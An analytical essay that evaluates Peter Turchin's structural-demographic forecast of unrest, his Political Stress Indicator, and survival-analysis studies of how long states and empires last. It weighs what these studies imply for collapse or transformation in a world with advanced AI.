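In 2010 Peter Turchin, an ecologist who became a historian, wrote in *Nature* that the United States and western Europe were likely to become less stable over the next decade. This was a much smaller event than the Singularity or Nightfall, but Turchin gave it a deadline, which Morris did not do for either of those. Ten years later Turchin and Korotayev, who had also studied the milestone lists, compared the forecast with counts of protests and riots and judged it accurate. This is the only case in which someone later checked a dated forecast from a theory of historical cycles.

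### Workers, elites and the state

Turchin's forecast came from structural-demographic theory, which the sociologist Jack Goldstone began to develop in the late 1970s. Goldstone (2017), in *Demographic Structural Theory*, recalls wondering why revolutions cluster, as they did in the mid-seventeenth century in Europe, the Ottoman Empire and China. He found a possible answer while preparing to help teach a course on the American baby boom. Population had grown substantially in the half-century before every major revolution or rebellion he examined between 1500 and 1900, but hardly at all in the calm periods of roughly 1450–1550 and 1660–1760. His doctoral committee rejected the proposal. Theda Skocpol, a leading scholar of revolutions, told him that people are not passive animals who rebel under population pressure.

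Goldstone argues that population growth leads to instability through its effects on three groups with different interests: ordinary people, elites and the state. When workers become more plentiful, wages fall and rents rise, which makes ordinary people poorer but enriches landowners and employers. More families can then afford to seek high office, but the number of offices grows slowly, so more of them are disappointed. Turchin calls this elite overproduction. The state meanwhile needs more revenue for a larger population and army, but elites resist paying it. Debt rises, trust in government falls, and some disappointed elites are ready to lead the discontented poor.

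Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, compare an outbreak of unrest to an earthquake. Pressure builds slowly and can be measured, but the event that releases it, such as a police killing, is hard or impossible to predict. The theory therefore forecasts periods of danger rather than particular revolts.

### A long cycle and a short one

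A crisis can eventually relieve the pressure that caused it, and the process then starts again. *Crises Averted* (Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) divides an idealised cycle into five stages. A cohesive society grows, then ordinary people lose ground while the rich prosper. Competition among elites intensifies, the state runs short of money and authority, and some event sets off a crisis. Turchin calls the whole sequence a secular cycle. It usually lasts two to three centuries, but its length varies with how fast each pressure builds.

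Turchin also describes a shorter cycle of about 50 years, which he calls the "fathers-and-sons" cycle and which is not part of structural-demographic theory. In his account, people who have lived through serious violence try to avoid more of it, while a later generation without that experience is more willing to fight. In the United States, this cycle peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, so the next peak was due around 2020. Turchin and Korotayev report that the cycle does not appear in Chinese data, and that the American peak expected around 1820 did not occur, perhaps because wages and opportunities were unusually good.

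Turchin's American evidence is a database of 1,590 riots, lynchings, terrorist attacks and other violent events, which he compiled for *Dynamics of political instability in the United States, 1780–2010* (2012). His statistical analysis found two main oscillations, and he identifies the longer one as the secular cycle. The data cover 230 years, about the length of one secular cycle, so American history alone can't show that the cycle repeats. The evidence for the shorter cycle is three peaks, separated by two intervals of 50 years.

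### The Political Stress Indicator

To turn the theory into a forecast, Turchin used a formula from Goldstone's work on early modern revolutions. The Political Stress Indicator (PSI) is a product of three terms, one for each group:

PSI = mass mobilisation potential × elite mobilisation potential × state fiscal distress

Mass mobilisation potential measures how ready ordinary people are to protest in the streets. It is (1/*w*) × the share of the population living in cities × the share aged 20 to 29. The relative wage, *w*, is a worker's wage divided by gross domestic product (GDP) per person. It falls whenever wages grow more slowly than GDP per person, even if workers can buy more than before.

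Elite mobilisation potential measures competition among elites. It is (1/*ε*) × *e*/*s*, where *ε* is average elite income divided by GDP per person, *e* is the elite share of the population, and *s* is the number of government employees per person. It rises when each member of the elite gets a smaller share of the economy's surplus, or when more of them compete for each government post.

State fiscal distress is national debt divided by GDP, multiplied by the share of people who distrust the government. The distrust figures come from a survey question about the government in Washington that pollsters first asked in 1958, so Turchin's indicator for the modern United States starts in that year.

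The next table gives a worked example for an imaginary country in which half the population has a job. Its urban share, age structure and government workforce stay the same.

| Term | What changes | Term multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Mass mobilisation potential | Relative wage falls from 1 to 0.8 | 1.25 |
| Elite mobilisation potential | Elites grow from 1% to 1.2% of the population | 1.2 |
| State fiscal distress | Debt rises from 60% to 75% of GDP, and distrust from 50% to 60% | 1.5 |
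| PSI | All of the above | 2.25 |

Because the PSI multiplies its three terms, it more than doubles even though no term rises by more than half. If Turchin had averaged the three increases, the PSI would have risen by only about 32%. Multiplication captures the idea that angry workers are more dangerous when they find leaders among the elite and the state is too weak to respond. Oddly, it also gives a PSI of zero to any country whose government has no debt, however poor and angry its people are.

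The elite term is the hardest to measure, and Turchin calculated it instead of counting elites. In his model, elite numbers grow whenever the relative wage is below a certain level, because employers keep more of what workers produce and some employers become rich. The elites divide the output left after wages. In the example, wages fall from 50% to 40% of output, so the surplus grows by a fifth. The number of elites also grows by a fifth, so average elite income stays the same. If elites had instead reached 1.5% of the population, the elite term would have risen by 88%.

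This makes it possible to use the model for forecasting, because elite numbers keep growing as long as wages stay low. But the relative wage now drives two of the three terms, so the indicator contains less independent evidence than its many inputs suggest.

### What Turchin published in 2010

In *The Science behind My Forecast for 2020*, Turchin (2020) explains that he began collecting American data in 2006–2007 because audiences kept asking where the United States was in its cycle. When *Nature* asked scientists for their forecasts for the coming decade, he already had a working model, and its results scared him. His contribution had to be very short. He published the model, with data up to 2011, in a longer article in 2013.

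Readers in 2010 therefore had a prediction and an outline of the reasoning, but no equations they could run. At least some thought the prediction rested on the shorter cycle. Lexington Institute's *Is America Entering A Period Of Political Instability?* summarised the letter as arguing that America and Europe were in a predictable 50-year cycle. Turchin and Korotayev later insisted that a good forecaster should measure the pressures rather than count the years since the last outbreak.

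Later accounts make Turchin's prediction more exact than it was. In 2010 he predicted the direction of change over a whole decade. Fifteen years later, *Crises Averted* described this as a forecast that 2020 would bring "a host of crises throughout the Global North". *When ripples become tidal waves* (2026), a press article, likewise says that Turchin predicted a particularly chaotic 2020 and seemed prescient after the pandemic. Turchin and Korotayev, however, wrote that the forecast did not concern any specific year and that nobody had used the theory to predict Covid-19.

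### Unrest after 2010

To check the forecast, Turchin and Korotayev took yearly counts of anti-government demonstrations and riots from the Cross-National Time-Series Data Archive, a long-running collection of statistics on more than 200 countries. An anti-government demonstration is a peaceful gathering of at least 100 people against the government or its policies. A riot is a violent demonstration or clash involving more than 100 people. Turchin and Korotayev compared the counts from 1946 to 2018 in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Italy and Spain. They left out Germany because its unification in 1990 would complicate the figures.

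In the United States, both measures peaked in the late 1960s, stayed low until 2010 and then rose about tenfold. The British figures peaked in the early 1980s, fell very low and also rose sharply after 2010. France, Italy and Spain had earlier peaks at different times, but unrest increased in all three after 2010.

Unrest had shifted from riots toward demonstrations. In the United States, riots dominated the peak of the 1960s, but after 2010 demonstrations were five times as frequent as riots. Britain went from about two riots per demonstration in the early 1980s to many more demonstrations than riots in the 2010s. A large increase in peaceful protest is a kind of instability, but it is much milder than the civil wars and revolutions that Goldstone set out to explain.

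Turchin and Korotayev finished the analysis in January 2020, before the pandemic and the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. In a postscript, they interpreted both events as adding to the pressure or releasing it. They warned that turbulence might last for years, because past periods of high instability typically lasted 10 to 15 years.

### How much credit does the theory deserve?

The trend before 2010 is the best evidence in Turchin's favour. Unrest had been falling for 25 to 40 years, depending on the country, so anyone who expected the decline to continue, or expected no change, would have been wrong. The psychologist Steven Pinker's well-known book on the long decline of violence came out in 2011, a year after the forecast. Turchin predicted a reversal, which is harder than extending a trend, as von Foerster and Morris did.

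Turchin and Korotayev graded the forecast themselves. They used other people's data and published their calculations, so others can repeat the work, but they chose the measures when the decade was almost over. They left out purges, revolutions and major government crises because, they argued, these are too rare in rich democracies to show a trend. That is reasonable, but it means they tested the forecast on milder events than the ones central to the theory.

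The data for the decisive years also come from a single archive. Turchin and Korotayev compared its American riot counts with Turchin's own database and found the same broad pattern, but that comparison ends in 2010, so it can't confirm the rise that came afterwards. The archive relies partly on newspapers, so changes in what journalists reported could have exaggerated the increase. Those changes are unlikely to explain all of a tenfold rise in the United States and simultaneous increases in four other countries.

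In his letter, Turchin called growing instability "likely" without giving a probability. Suppose he meant 80%, and a well-informed person without his model would have said 40%. The rise in instability was then twice as probable under his model, a likelihood ratio of 2, which is only modest evidence for it. If the other person would have said 8%, the ratio would be 10. Nobody recorded such a comparison estimate in 2010, so we can't say how surprising the rise was. Before 2020, Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias that Turchin's 50-year pattern "mildly" raised his own expectation of instability around that year. He noted that Turchin had found the pattern in Roman and French history but not in Chinese history.

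Turchin and Korotayev did not score any baseline forecast either, and two simple ones would have done well. The first uses only the dates of earlier peaks in unrest, around 1870, 1920 and 1970, to predict another around 2020, without any data on wages, elites or debt. The second predicts that unrest will rise after decades of calm. It rests on Turchin and Korotayev's own observation that peaceful periods of 25 to 50 years are common in history and that violence has followed each one studied in detail. The forecast succeeded, but its success doesn't show that the PSI added anything to these simple rules.

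The forecast covered western Europe, so the rise in unrest in France, Italy and Spain counts in its favour. But nobody had built a full model for those three countries by 2020, and the British model dates from 2017, when most of the decade was over. If unrest rose about as much in countries where pressure hadn't been measured as in those where it had, the cause could be something they shared, such as the 2008 financial crisis, the spread of social media, or protest movements copying one another. Turchin and Korotayev acknowledge that the PSI leaves out outside influences, such as world food prices and revolutions in similar countries. They also say that each country needs its own model, which makes it harder to count unrest elsewhere as a success for the American model.

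A fair comparison would have included countries where the PSI was low. If unrest had stayed low there and risen where the PSI was high, the evidence for the indicator would have been much stronger.

Turchin and Korotayev reply that they never meant the whole theory to rest on one forecast. Their main evidence comes from what they call retrodiction, which means testing the theory on past events that weren't used to build it. They list about twenty detailed studies, from the fall of the Roman Republic to the Arab Spring in Egypt. Retrodiction is a legitimate method in sciences that can't run experiments. They also admit that Goldstone's first cases were partly circular. But almost all the cases on the list are crises, so they can show that pressure was high before a breakdown, but not how often pressure was equally high without a breakdown.

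### Objections to elite overproduction

Critics have concentrated on Turchin's thesis about elites, which Persuasion's *There Is No Surplus Elite in America* calls "conceptually confused and empirically false". The term "elite" is hard to define. A reader of Turchin's 2020 account could not find a definition in it and asked who counts as elite. Landed nobles in a medieval kingdom are fairly easy to count, but a modern elite might mean millionaires, politicians or everyone with a law degree, and these groups can grow at different rates.

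Wood From Eden's *The philosophy of Peter Turchin* finds the theory plausible for pre-modern societies, where starving people take desperate risks and nobles trained to fight turn on each other when their positions are in danger. It is more doubtful about modern America, where a graduate who can't find a job in politics or law has lost far less than a landless knight and can usually find other work. Turchin needs to show that disappointment alone has a similar effect.

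According to *Work on Structural-Demographic Theory* on Peter Turchin's website, *Le Monde* published an article in October 2026 in which sociologists objected to using elite overproduction to explain young people's anger. In the same article, Turchin opposed restricting access to universities, although his theory might seem to recommend it because fewer graduates would mean fewer people competing for elite posts.

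In *Using AI to model future societal instability*, the Oxford researchers Zeng, Blank and Schroeder offer a rival forecast. They expect the main strain to come from ageing populations, which leave fewer workers to pay for more pensions and health care. In their four-country comparison, the working-age share of China's population is on course to fall by about 15 percentage points between 2010 and 2050, against at most four in the United States and about two in Sweden and India.

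For 2029–2050 they predict a fiscal crisis in China, pressure for higher taxes in India, and stability in Sweden and the United States, although the United States may struggle to agree on how to pay for pensions. They see Donald Trump's presidency and European populism as a gradual political shift rather than a crisis in Turchin's sense. They point out that groups with high status and low incomes have long existed without causing instability.

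The United States is a better place than China to test the two accounts, because Turchin expects continuing turmoil there and Zeng and colleagues expect stability. Both accounts predict trouble in China. The share of Chinese adults with higher education is rising steeply, so Zeng and colleagues argue that Turchin's theory implies serious instability there, unless the government represses it. Their own model also predicts trouble, so China could help to decide between the accounts only if researchers separate the causes that each proposes.

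Their forecast is no more precise than Turchin's. They extended the last three years of data on government revenue and spending in a straight line to 2050, but gave no probabilities and did not define a fiscal crisis. They also asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for its own projection and thought the answer overlapped with theirs. But Claude projected that China's deficit would narrow slightly, from 9% of GDP to 8%, which hardly suggests a crisis. Claude also projected that India's working-age share would rise, while the researchers' data showed it falling. More usefully, they propose forecasting tournaments in which social scientists register their predictions in advance.

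Turchin is now attempting a stricter test. In September 2025, he and Georg Orlandi published a PSI for Japan, with projections to 2050 under several scenarios. This time the model is public before the events. They plan to check the projections after ten years and to compare the theory's explanations with others. But one of the scenarios may fit whatever happens, so it matters that they say beforehand which one applies under which policies.

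### How differently past crises ended

Even if we could reliably predict a crisis, we would still not know how it would end. Turchin and Korotayev wrote in 2020 that in every case that researchers had studied in detail, peaceful phases had given way to surging violence, state breakdown and recurrent civil war. To avoid relying on a few famous examples, they and other researchers built the Crisis Database (CrisisDB). It records 168 crises from prehistory to the post-industrial age in many parts of the world, along with consequences such as wars, epidemics and constitutional reforms.

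In *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way*, Hoyer, Holder and colleagues (2025) report that these consequences were uncorrelated with one another and largely unpredictable. Knowing that a crisis included a civil war, for example, would not help much in guessing whether it also included an epidemic or a constitutional reform. They conclude that there was no typical crisis. The finding carries extra weight because Turchin and Korotayev, who had the most reason to look for a common pattern, co-wrote the paper.

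*Crises Averted* compares the pattern to a ginkgo leaf, with a narrow stem and a broad blade, because societies enter crises under similar pressures but leave them in many different ways. It measures severity by counting how many of 15 possible bad outcomes each society suffered. The French Wars of Religion are near the severe end, with massacres, an assassinated king and over three million deaths from violence, hunger and disease. Early republican Rome, England in the early to mid-nineteenth century, Russia under Alexander II and the United States in the Progressive Era are near the other end. All four had early signs of serious trouble but escaped the worst of it.

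Some governments averted a crisis through reforms that improved people's lives, while others did so by suppressing dissent or relying on colonies. Russia had a revolution in 1917, so whether it averted a crisis depends on the end date chosen. Hoyer and colleagues accept that structural-demographic theory was not designed to explain these differences, and that a rising PSI makes some crisis more likely without indicating its form or severity.

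### Using language models to record the past

A larger database might reveal patterns that 168 cases don't, but collecting historical data by hand is slow. *Persuasively Wrong* (Zsambok, 2026) describes this work as a bottleneck for Seshat, the global history database to which Turchin's team contributes. Collaborators in Hong Kong had hired more than 100 research assistants for years to extract data from Chinese excavation reports, which Turchin's team could not afford.

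The team therefore tried using large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to locate the crisis phases of past states systematically (Reddish 2026, *The Feverish Library*). They used the models to find assassinations, civil wars, rural uprisings and similar events in 571 states and other political units, from the 31st century BCE to the present (Holder 2026, *Unravelling Hallucinations*).

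The models saved some labour but created more, because people had to check their answers. The titles of the first two posts refer to a familiar weakness of language models, which can invent a revolt and describe it as fluently as a real one. Revolts invented at random would only blur the historical pattern, but errors concentrated in certain periods could create a false one. The models learned from books that give far more space to the fall of Rome than to quiet provinces, and probably from descriptions of Turchin's theory, so they might report more unrest in the periods where the theory predicts it. Checking the events they report would remove false ones, but finding those they missed requires going back to the sources.

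Turchin has also turned to evidence that depends less on written accounts. In April 2026 he described buried coin hoards as a measure of instability, since people bury money in dangerous times and those who die can't retrieve it. *When ripples become tidal waves* reports that the team currently uses AI to gather and classify data, although Zsambok hopes machine learning will eventually improve the forecasts too.

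### From unrest to a singularity

Turchin has written about AI as a social problem as well as a research tool. You On AI's *Peter Turchin* cites his essay "When A.I. Comes for the Elites", whose title fits AI into his theory as a threat to people in elite jobs. Small Wars Journal (2025) makes a version of this argument. Automation eliminated an estimated 400,000 US jobs between 1990 and 2007, mostly among workers without a college education. Generative AI instead threatens office work, and high earners and graduates are among the most exposed. If it eliminated many professional jobs, the number of disappointed elites could rise quickly even if universities produced no more graduates than they do now.

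The effect on the PSI is less clear than this suggests. Suppose AI doubles GDP per person in the imaginary country from the earlier example, while wages rise by half and government debt stays the same. The relative wage falls from 1 to 0.75, which raises the first term by a third, although workers are better off. Debt halves relative to GDP. If the number of elites stays the same, the PSI falls by almost half. If the number of elites grows by half, the PSI rises by a fifth. No past economy grew in this way, so the historical cases can't show which assumption about elites is more realistic, or whether workers would rebel over a smaller share of a much larger income.

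More advanced AI could also change the relationships the theory assumes. In the model, workers matter because they can strike and riot, and elites matter because they can lead those workers. The state needs taxes and the loyalty of soldiers and officials. If machines did most of the work and much of the policing, a government might survive with a hostile population and little public trust. The same PSI could then indicate a very different risk of instability than it did in France in 1789.

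Turchin's forecast was also much narrower than a prediction of how a singularity would turn out. He predicted that unrest would rise within certain countries, which is compatible with lasting acceleration, levelling off, collapse or extinction. Riots might push one government to restrict AI and another to use more of it for surveillance, and a technology developed in one country could affect all the others regardless of their PSI. Crises with similar causes ended very differently even in societies without advanced AI, so a correct forecast of unrest would give little reason to expect any one of these four outcomes.

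## Records of how long states and empires lasted

Turchin's theory predicts when a society will come under strain, but past societies came out of similar strain in very different ways. Other researchers set the causes aside and study how long states lasted and whether old states were more likely to fall than young ones. If the same pattern held for every large society, researchers could calculate the chance that a global society with advanced AI ends within, say, 50 years without needing to understand AI.

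### Does the risk of ending rise with age?

These researchers use survival analysis, a method for studying deaths in medicine and breakdowns in engineering. For each age, they calculate what share of the states that reached it ended soon afterwards. This gives the hazard rate, the chance that a state that has lasted until now ends in the next period. If the hazard rate is the same at every age, old states are no more fragile than new ones, but if it rises with age, states become more fragile as they get older, as people do.

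If states end at a constant hazard rate, their lifespans follow an exponential distribution, with many short lives and a few very long ones. The chance of lasting at least another *t* years is e^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the mean lifespan. With a mean of 220 years, a state has a chance of e^(−50/220), or about 80%, of lasting another 50 years, and about a 20% chance of ending within that time. These chances are the same for a new state and one that has lasted 400 years, because the formula doesn't depend on age.

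The 220-year mean comes from *The Life-Spans of Empires* (Arbesman, 2011), a study of 41 empires that existed between 3000 BCE and 600 CE. Arbesman found that their lifespans fitted an exponential distribution, so an empire's risk of collapse did not depend on its age. In *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, Ciliberti (2025) repeated the analysis with 168 empires and also found an exponential distribution, with a mean of 298 years. The median was 210 years, close to the 207 that an exponential distribution with this mean implies. His formal test found no significant misfit (*p* = 0.71), though the *p*-value is somewhat too high because he estimated the mean from the same data.

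By contrast, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) found in *The vulnerability of aging states* that the risk of ending rose steeply over roughly the first two centuries and then levelled off. According to Resilience, they got similar results from two databases, one of 324 states and one of 291. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) quotes co-author Tim Kohler, an archaeologist, who thinks droughts and catastrophes are often just triggers, and that a society's internal condition determines whether they bring it down.

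The next table shows how much a rising hazard rate could matter. The mean lifespan is about 220 years in every column. In the third column, the hazard rate rises linearly from zero for 200 years and then stays at 0.76% a year, which is roughly the shape that Scheffer and colleagues describe. In the last column, it keeps rising. I chose both curves for illustration and did not fit them to data.

| Age of the state now | Constant hazard | Rising for 200 years, then level | Rising without limit |
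|---|---|---|---|
| New | 20% | 5% | 4% |
| 100 years | 20% | 21% | 18% |
| 200 years | 20% | 32% | 31% |
| 400 years | 20% | 32% | 50% |

The percentages are the chance that a state will end within the next 50 years. The constant hazard rate and the ageing curve give nearly the same risk for a state that is 100 years old, but for a new state the constant rate gives a risk four times as high.

### Why the studies disagree

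The disagreement could be partly due to sample size, because 41 empires are too few to reveal a moderate change in risk. But Ciliberti studied 168 and still found no sign of ageing.

The studies also seem to measure age from different starting points. Scheffer and colleagues counted from a state's formation. Arbesman used data from the political scientist Rein Taagepera, and the list of that data in Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* gives each empire an "adulthood" date instead of a founding date. Rome, for example, reaches adulthood in about the year 0 and lasts four centuries, although it ruled a large territory long before then. A state that fell apart while it was still small would probably not be on the list.

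Only one of the 41 empires on the list lasted less than 50 years, whereas an exponential distribution with the same mean would predict eight or nine. This could be evidence that states become more likely to collapse as they age, but it could equally reflect a gap in the records. A kingdom that lasted fifteen years in 1500 BCE may have left nothing for archaeologists to find. If short-lived states are missing from a database, young states look safer than they were, and the risk of collapse appears to rise with age even if it was constant. The same gap could affect the databases that Scheffer and colleagues used. Ciliberti's sample includes modern states such as the Third Reich and the First Mexican Empire, from a period when even brief states left plenty of documents. That may be one reason his data fit a constant hazard rate better.

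A mixture of strong and weak states can hide ageing too. Suppose half of all states have a 1% chance of ending each year, the other half have a 0.2% chance, and these chances never change. The average risk is 0.6% at first. After 200 years most of the weak states have ended, and the average risk among the survivors is 0.33%. The levelling-off after two centuries could mean that states stop ageing, or that the survivors are mostly the stronger states.

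Other studies differ on how a state's risk of ending changes with age. *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences* finds a constant risk in data compiled by Luke Kemp, one of Scheffer's co-authors. *Cliophysics*, a study of African polities, finds that in some countries the risk starts high, falls for a time and then rises again. I think the records support a typical lifespan of two to three centuries much better than they support any particular relation between risk and age.

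### What counts as an end

All these calculations depend on what the researchers count as an end. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) describes the larger of Scheffer's two databases, which now covers more than 440 states from 3100 BCE to 2021. An end date in MOROS can mark the breakdown of political, economic and social institutions. It can also mark a change of political form, such as Rome's move from republic to empire, or a coup that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another. In the last two cases, most people kept their homes, farms and skills, and the same cities went on trading.

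MOROS includes many endings that were not collapses, and it also leaves out some of the best-known collapses. Kemp excluded 30 polities, including the Maya, the Indus Valley civilisation, Minoan Crete and Rapa Nui (Easter Island), because their dates were too uncertain or it was unclear whether they were states.

The estimated chance that an empire will end depends on what counts as one empire. Arbesman's data contain five Egyptian empires, from the Old Kingdom to the Ptolemies, which lasted about 360 years on average. If the risk of ending is constant over time, an empire with that mean lifespan has a 13% chance of ending within 50 years. If we instead count Egypt as one society that lasted nearly 2,800 years, the chance falls to less than 2%. Ciliberti's data mix the two ways of counting, since he treats Rome and Byzantium as one empire but counts each Chinese dynasty separately.

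Kemp accepts that the mixture is a problem and wants to separate real collapses from changes in the ruling elite. CSER, a research centre in Cambridge, describes a stricter version of the data that counts a state as ended only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years. This would remove many coups and dynastic changes, but a conquered province can still be prosperous, and a state can keep its independence while most of its people die in an epidemic.

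The rule matters even more for a singularity. If AI completely changed government and work and everyone became richer, a historian using the broad definition might record the end of the old state, just as MOROS records the end of the Roman Republic. So a high hazard rate could occur with lasting acceleration as well as with collapse.

Empires often ended without a long territorial decline that could have served as a warning. Ciliberti estimated each empire's size by the number of modern countries it covered. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew to their maximum size and stayed there until they ended. Longer-lived ones shrank over about the last fifth of their lives, but were still close to their average size at the end.

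### Tainter and the rising cost of complexity

A good explanation of why a state would become more fragile with age needs something that changes over time. Droughts, invasions and class conflict are poor explanations on their own because, as Roman points out, most societies had survived many such crises before the one that supposedly ended them.

Joseph Tainter proposes that societies become more vulnerable to collapse as the return on added complexity falls. Societies solve problems by adding officials, soldiers, roads and colonies, and the early additions are usually the most useful. Suppose a kingdom needs 100 sacks of grain a year to feed every hundred tax collectors. The first hundred collect 1,000 sacks from the best land, the second hundred collect 300 from poorer farms, and the third hundred collect only 80. The third group eats more grain than it collects, but the king may be unable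 to dismiss it if the same men guard the border. The kingdom has also used up its easy sources of revenue, so a drought it would once have survived can now cause it to collapse.

This explains why states grow more fragile and why the event that finally ends them appears random. But it is hard to test, because researchers would have to measure the burdens and benefits of complexity in the decades before a collapse, and ancient records seldom allow that.

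Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, turn the idea into an equation for territory:

growth rate = *r* × (1 − e^(*αt*))

Here *t* is the number of years after the empire's peak, *r* is its drive to expand, and the exponential term is the burden of running it. For Britain, *α* is about 7% a year, so the burden doubles roughly every ten years. The burden cancels half of the drive to expand ten years before the peak and all of it at the peak. Ten years after the peak, the empire is shrinking about as fast as it once grew.

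Roman and colleagues report that this curve follows the territory of 14 empires, including those of Britain, the Mongols, Napoleon and Nazi Germany. They also compare the burden with historical records. Britain's Colonial Service grew from about 1,000 officers in 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954. They estimate this growth at 5–7% a year, which is close to the fitted *α*.

I doubt this is much of a test of Tainter. The burden in the equation grows with time alone, so it rises as fast for an empire that stopped expanding as for one that doubled in size. The equation also makes decline inevitable, and all 14 empires had declined, so the sample could not have contradicted that prediction. Roman and colleagues removed some abrupt losses of territory from the data as probable artefacts, including a 90% fall in Portugal's area between 1820 and 1822. But Brazil did become independent from Portugal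 in 1822. Sudden losses are the best evidence against a smooth decline, and Ciliberti found that sudden endings were common.

Even if Tainter is right about the past, AI could make collapse either less or more likely. Much of the cost of complexity comes from paying people to gather information and supervise one another. If AI did this work cheaply, a society could support more complexity. States have outgrown earlier limits. Taagepera's *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* finds sudden increases in their size around 3000 BC, 600 BC and AD 1600. But governments and companies might use cheap administration to create so many rules and systems that nobody could repair them after a failure. Bostrom adds that advanced technology may not need a more complex social organisation, in which case Tainter's limit would not stop it.

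### Kemp's *Goliath's Curse*

In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Kemp retells human history as a series of collapses, which he blames more on domination than on administrative cost. His "Goliaths" are large hierarchies in which a few people control the rest by force. As a Goliath grows, its rulers take more, inequality widens, and a drought or an invader can break the society more easily. Ordinary people sometimes lived better after such a state fell, because its taxes and forced labour ended with it.

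Scheffer and colleagues also list growing inequality and extractive institutions, environmental damage, and complexity among the possible causes of ageing. But researchers can't distinguish between these causes using lifespans alone, since each would make a state's risk of falling rise with age. To test Kemp's explanation, they would need to measure inequality in many states of the same age and see whether the more unequal ones fell sooner.

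On Kemp's view, the main question about AI is who controls it. His chapter on MOROS attributes global risks largely to a small number of powerful states and state-backed corporations. By this reasoning, AI that helped a few rulers watch and police everyone else would make a Goliath stronger in the short run and more brittle later. The later brittleness is less certain than the early strength, because past rulers depended on soldiers and taxpayers who could desert them, and rulers with capable machines might not need either. An unequal society could then last much longer than the historical record suggests.

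*Goliath's Curse* received warm reviews. In *The New York Times Book Review*, Ed Simon credited it with a novel theory of how civilisations develop, and compared it to the economist Thomas Piketty filtered through the film *Mad Max: Fury Road*. Henry Marsh, quoted on Penguin's page for the book, thought it explained "why we are probably reaching humanity's end days", but the quotation gives no date. A publisher chose both lines to sell the book, so they are no guide to how well its evidence holds up.

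### Recovery and the argument against endless cycles

Collapse matters much less in the long run if people recover from it. Egypt recovered several times. In Arbesman's data, gaps of about two to three centuries separate its five empires. The real gaps were probably shorter, since each new state had to grow before it reached "adulthood". According to the University of Exeter's announcement of the ageing study, some past societies survived their crises and lived much longer, but had to reinvent themselves to do so.

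Egypt had favourable conditions for recovery, though, because the Nile kept flooding the fields, most people kept farming, and neighbouring societies preserved writing and metalworking. A list of large empires also over-represents places that recovered, since a place that never again had a large state appears on it only once. We therefore can't use such a list to estimate how often recovery failed.

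After a worldwide collapse, no neighbouring society would be left to copy from. Bostrom still finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that humanity would survive but could never rebuild from. He may well be right, since survivors could learn from books, ruins and scrap metal, although they would have less coal and oil within easy reach than the first industrial societies had. This remains a judgement, because nobody has observed such a collapse.

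Recovery is one assumption behind Bostrom's argument in the first section that extinction or a permanent technological transformation will eventually end any cycle of collapse and recovery. He adds that endless cycles would need a finely balanced cause that brought down every advanced civilisation, including those that foresaw it, without ever killing everyone.

The argument fails if the chance of leaving the cycle shrinks fast enough, as two examples show. Suppose the chance is 10% in the first cycle and halves each time. The chances then add up to 20%, and the cycles have about an 81% probability of never ending. If the chance instead falls to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of its first value, the sum grows without limit and the cycles are certain to end. But that may take a very long time, since the cycles have a 69% probability of continuing for at least twenty rounds and about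 a 24% probability of continuing for a million.

A technological transformation could become less likely with each civilisation if every one used up metals and fuels that the next needed to get beyond the cycle. But this would not protect anyone from extinction, and a steady risk of extinction is enough for Bostrom's conclusion, so I find it convincing, at least over very long periods.

Another assumption is that both exits are permanent. Extinction is permanent, but Bostrom allows that a transformed civilisation might later fall back to something like the present human condition. He expects the yearly chance of this to decline. If it did happen, the cycles could start again.

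The argument also doesn't establish whether transformation or extinction would come first. If each cycle has a 9% chance of transformation and a 1% chance of extinction, the cycles have a 90% chance of ending in transformation; if the two figures are swapped, they have a 90% chance of ending in extinction. We can't estimate these probabilities from history, because it contains no global collapse and no transformation of this kind, and observers exist only where extinction did not happen.

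### Applying the record to a global society

Past states often fell to their neighbours. In the simulation in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, only 30% of states collapsed because of internal pressures, and growing neighbours annexed the rest. If real states followed the same pattern, with a mean lifespan of 220 years, a state would have about a 20% chance of ending within 50 years, but only about a 7% chance of collapsing from within. The 7% figure may be too low for a global society. Such a society can't be annexed, but it resembles the simulation's largest empires more than its average state, and all of those empires collapsed from within because they had few rivals able to conquer them.

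Competition is also the usual explanation for a constant hazard rate. Arbesman and Ciliberti both refer to the "Red Queen" effect, named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must keep running to stay in place. A state that improves gains no lasting safety, because its rivals improve too. Without rivals, there is no reason to expect the hazard rate to stay constant.

The world is not yet a single state. Taagepera calculates that the effective number of separate political units, measured by area, fell from nearly a million to 24 over 5,000 years, and that the trend reaches one in about the year 4000. The record of past states may therefore still be a fair guide to whether a particular government survives the arrival of advanced AI. It is a much poorer guide to what happens to the economy, technology and supply chains that governments share. The nearest precedent for a failure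 of those shared systems is the network of Bronze Age states around the eastern Mediterranean, which collapsed over several decades around 1177 BCE. But that network covered only one region, and people elsewhere carried on.

Scheffer warns that modern societies can't expect to be immune to the mechanisms that brought down states for millennia. That is reasonable, but turning the warning into a probability requires an age for the global society, and the choice of starting date changes the result more than anything in the databases does. On the risk curve that rises for 200 years and then levels off, the chance of ending within 50 years is 32% if the global society began with Columbus, about 500 years ago, and 18% if it began at the end of the Second World War, 80 years ago. If advanced AI makes it a new kind of society that has hardly begun, the chance is 5%.

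The astrophysicist J. R. Gott proposed a method that needs only one case. He assumed that we are not observing a thing at a special moment in its life, so there is a 95% chance that we are seeing it during the middle 95% of its existence. In that case, its remaining life is between 1/39 of its present age and 39 times that age. Roman reports that this gives humanity between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. For an industrial society about 250 years old, it gives between 6 and 9,750 more years. The assumption is also doubtful here, because anyone who expects a singularity soon believes that we are living at a special moment.

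## Earlier technological revolutions as models for AI

Gott's limits are so wide because his method uses only a society's age. Forecasters who treat AI as a technology have more evidence, because historians have documented in some detail how railways, electricity and computers spread. But the forecasters disagree about which of these technologies AI resembles and in what respect, so their forecasts range from another half-century of ordinary change to a complete break with the past.

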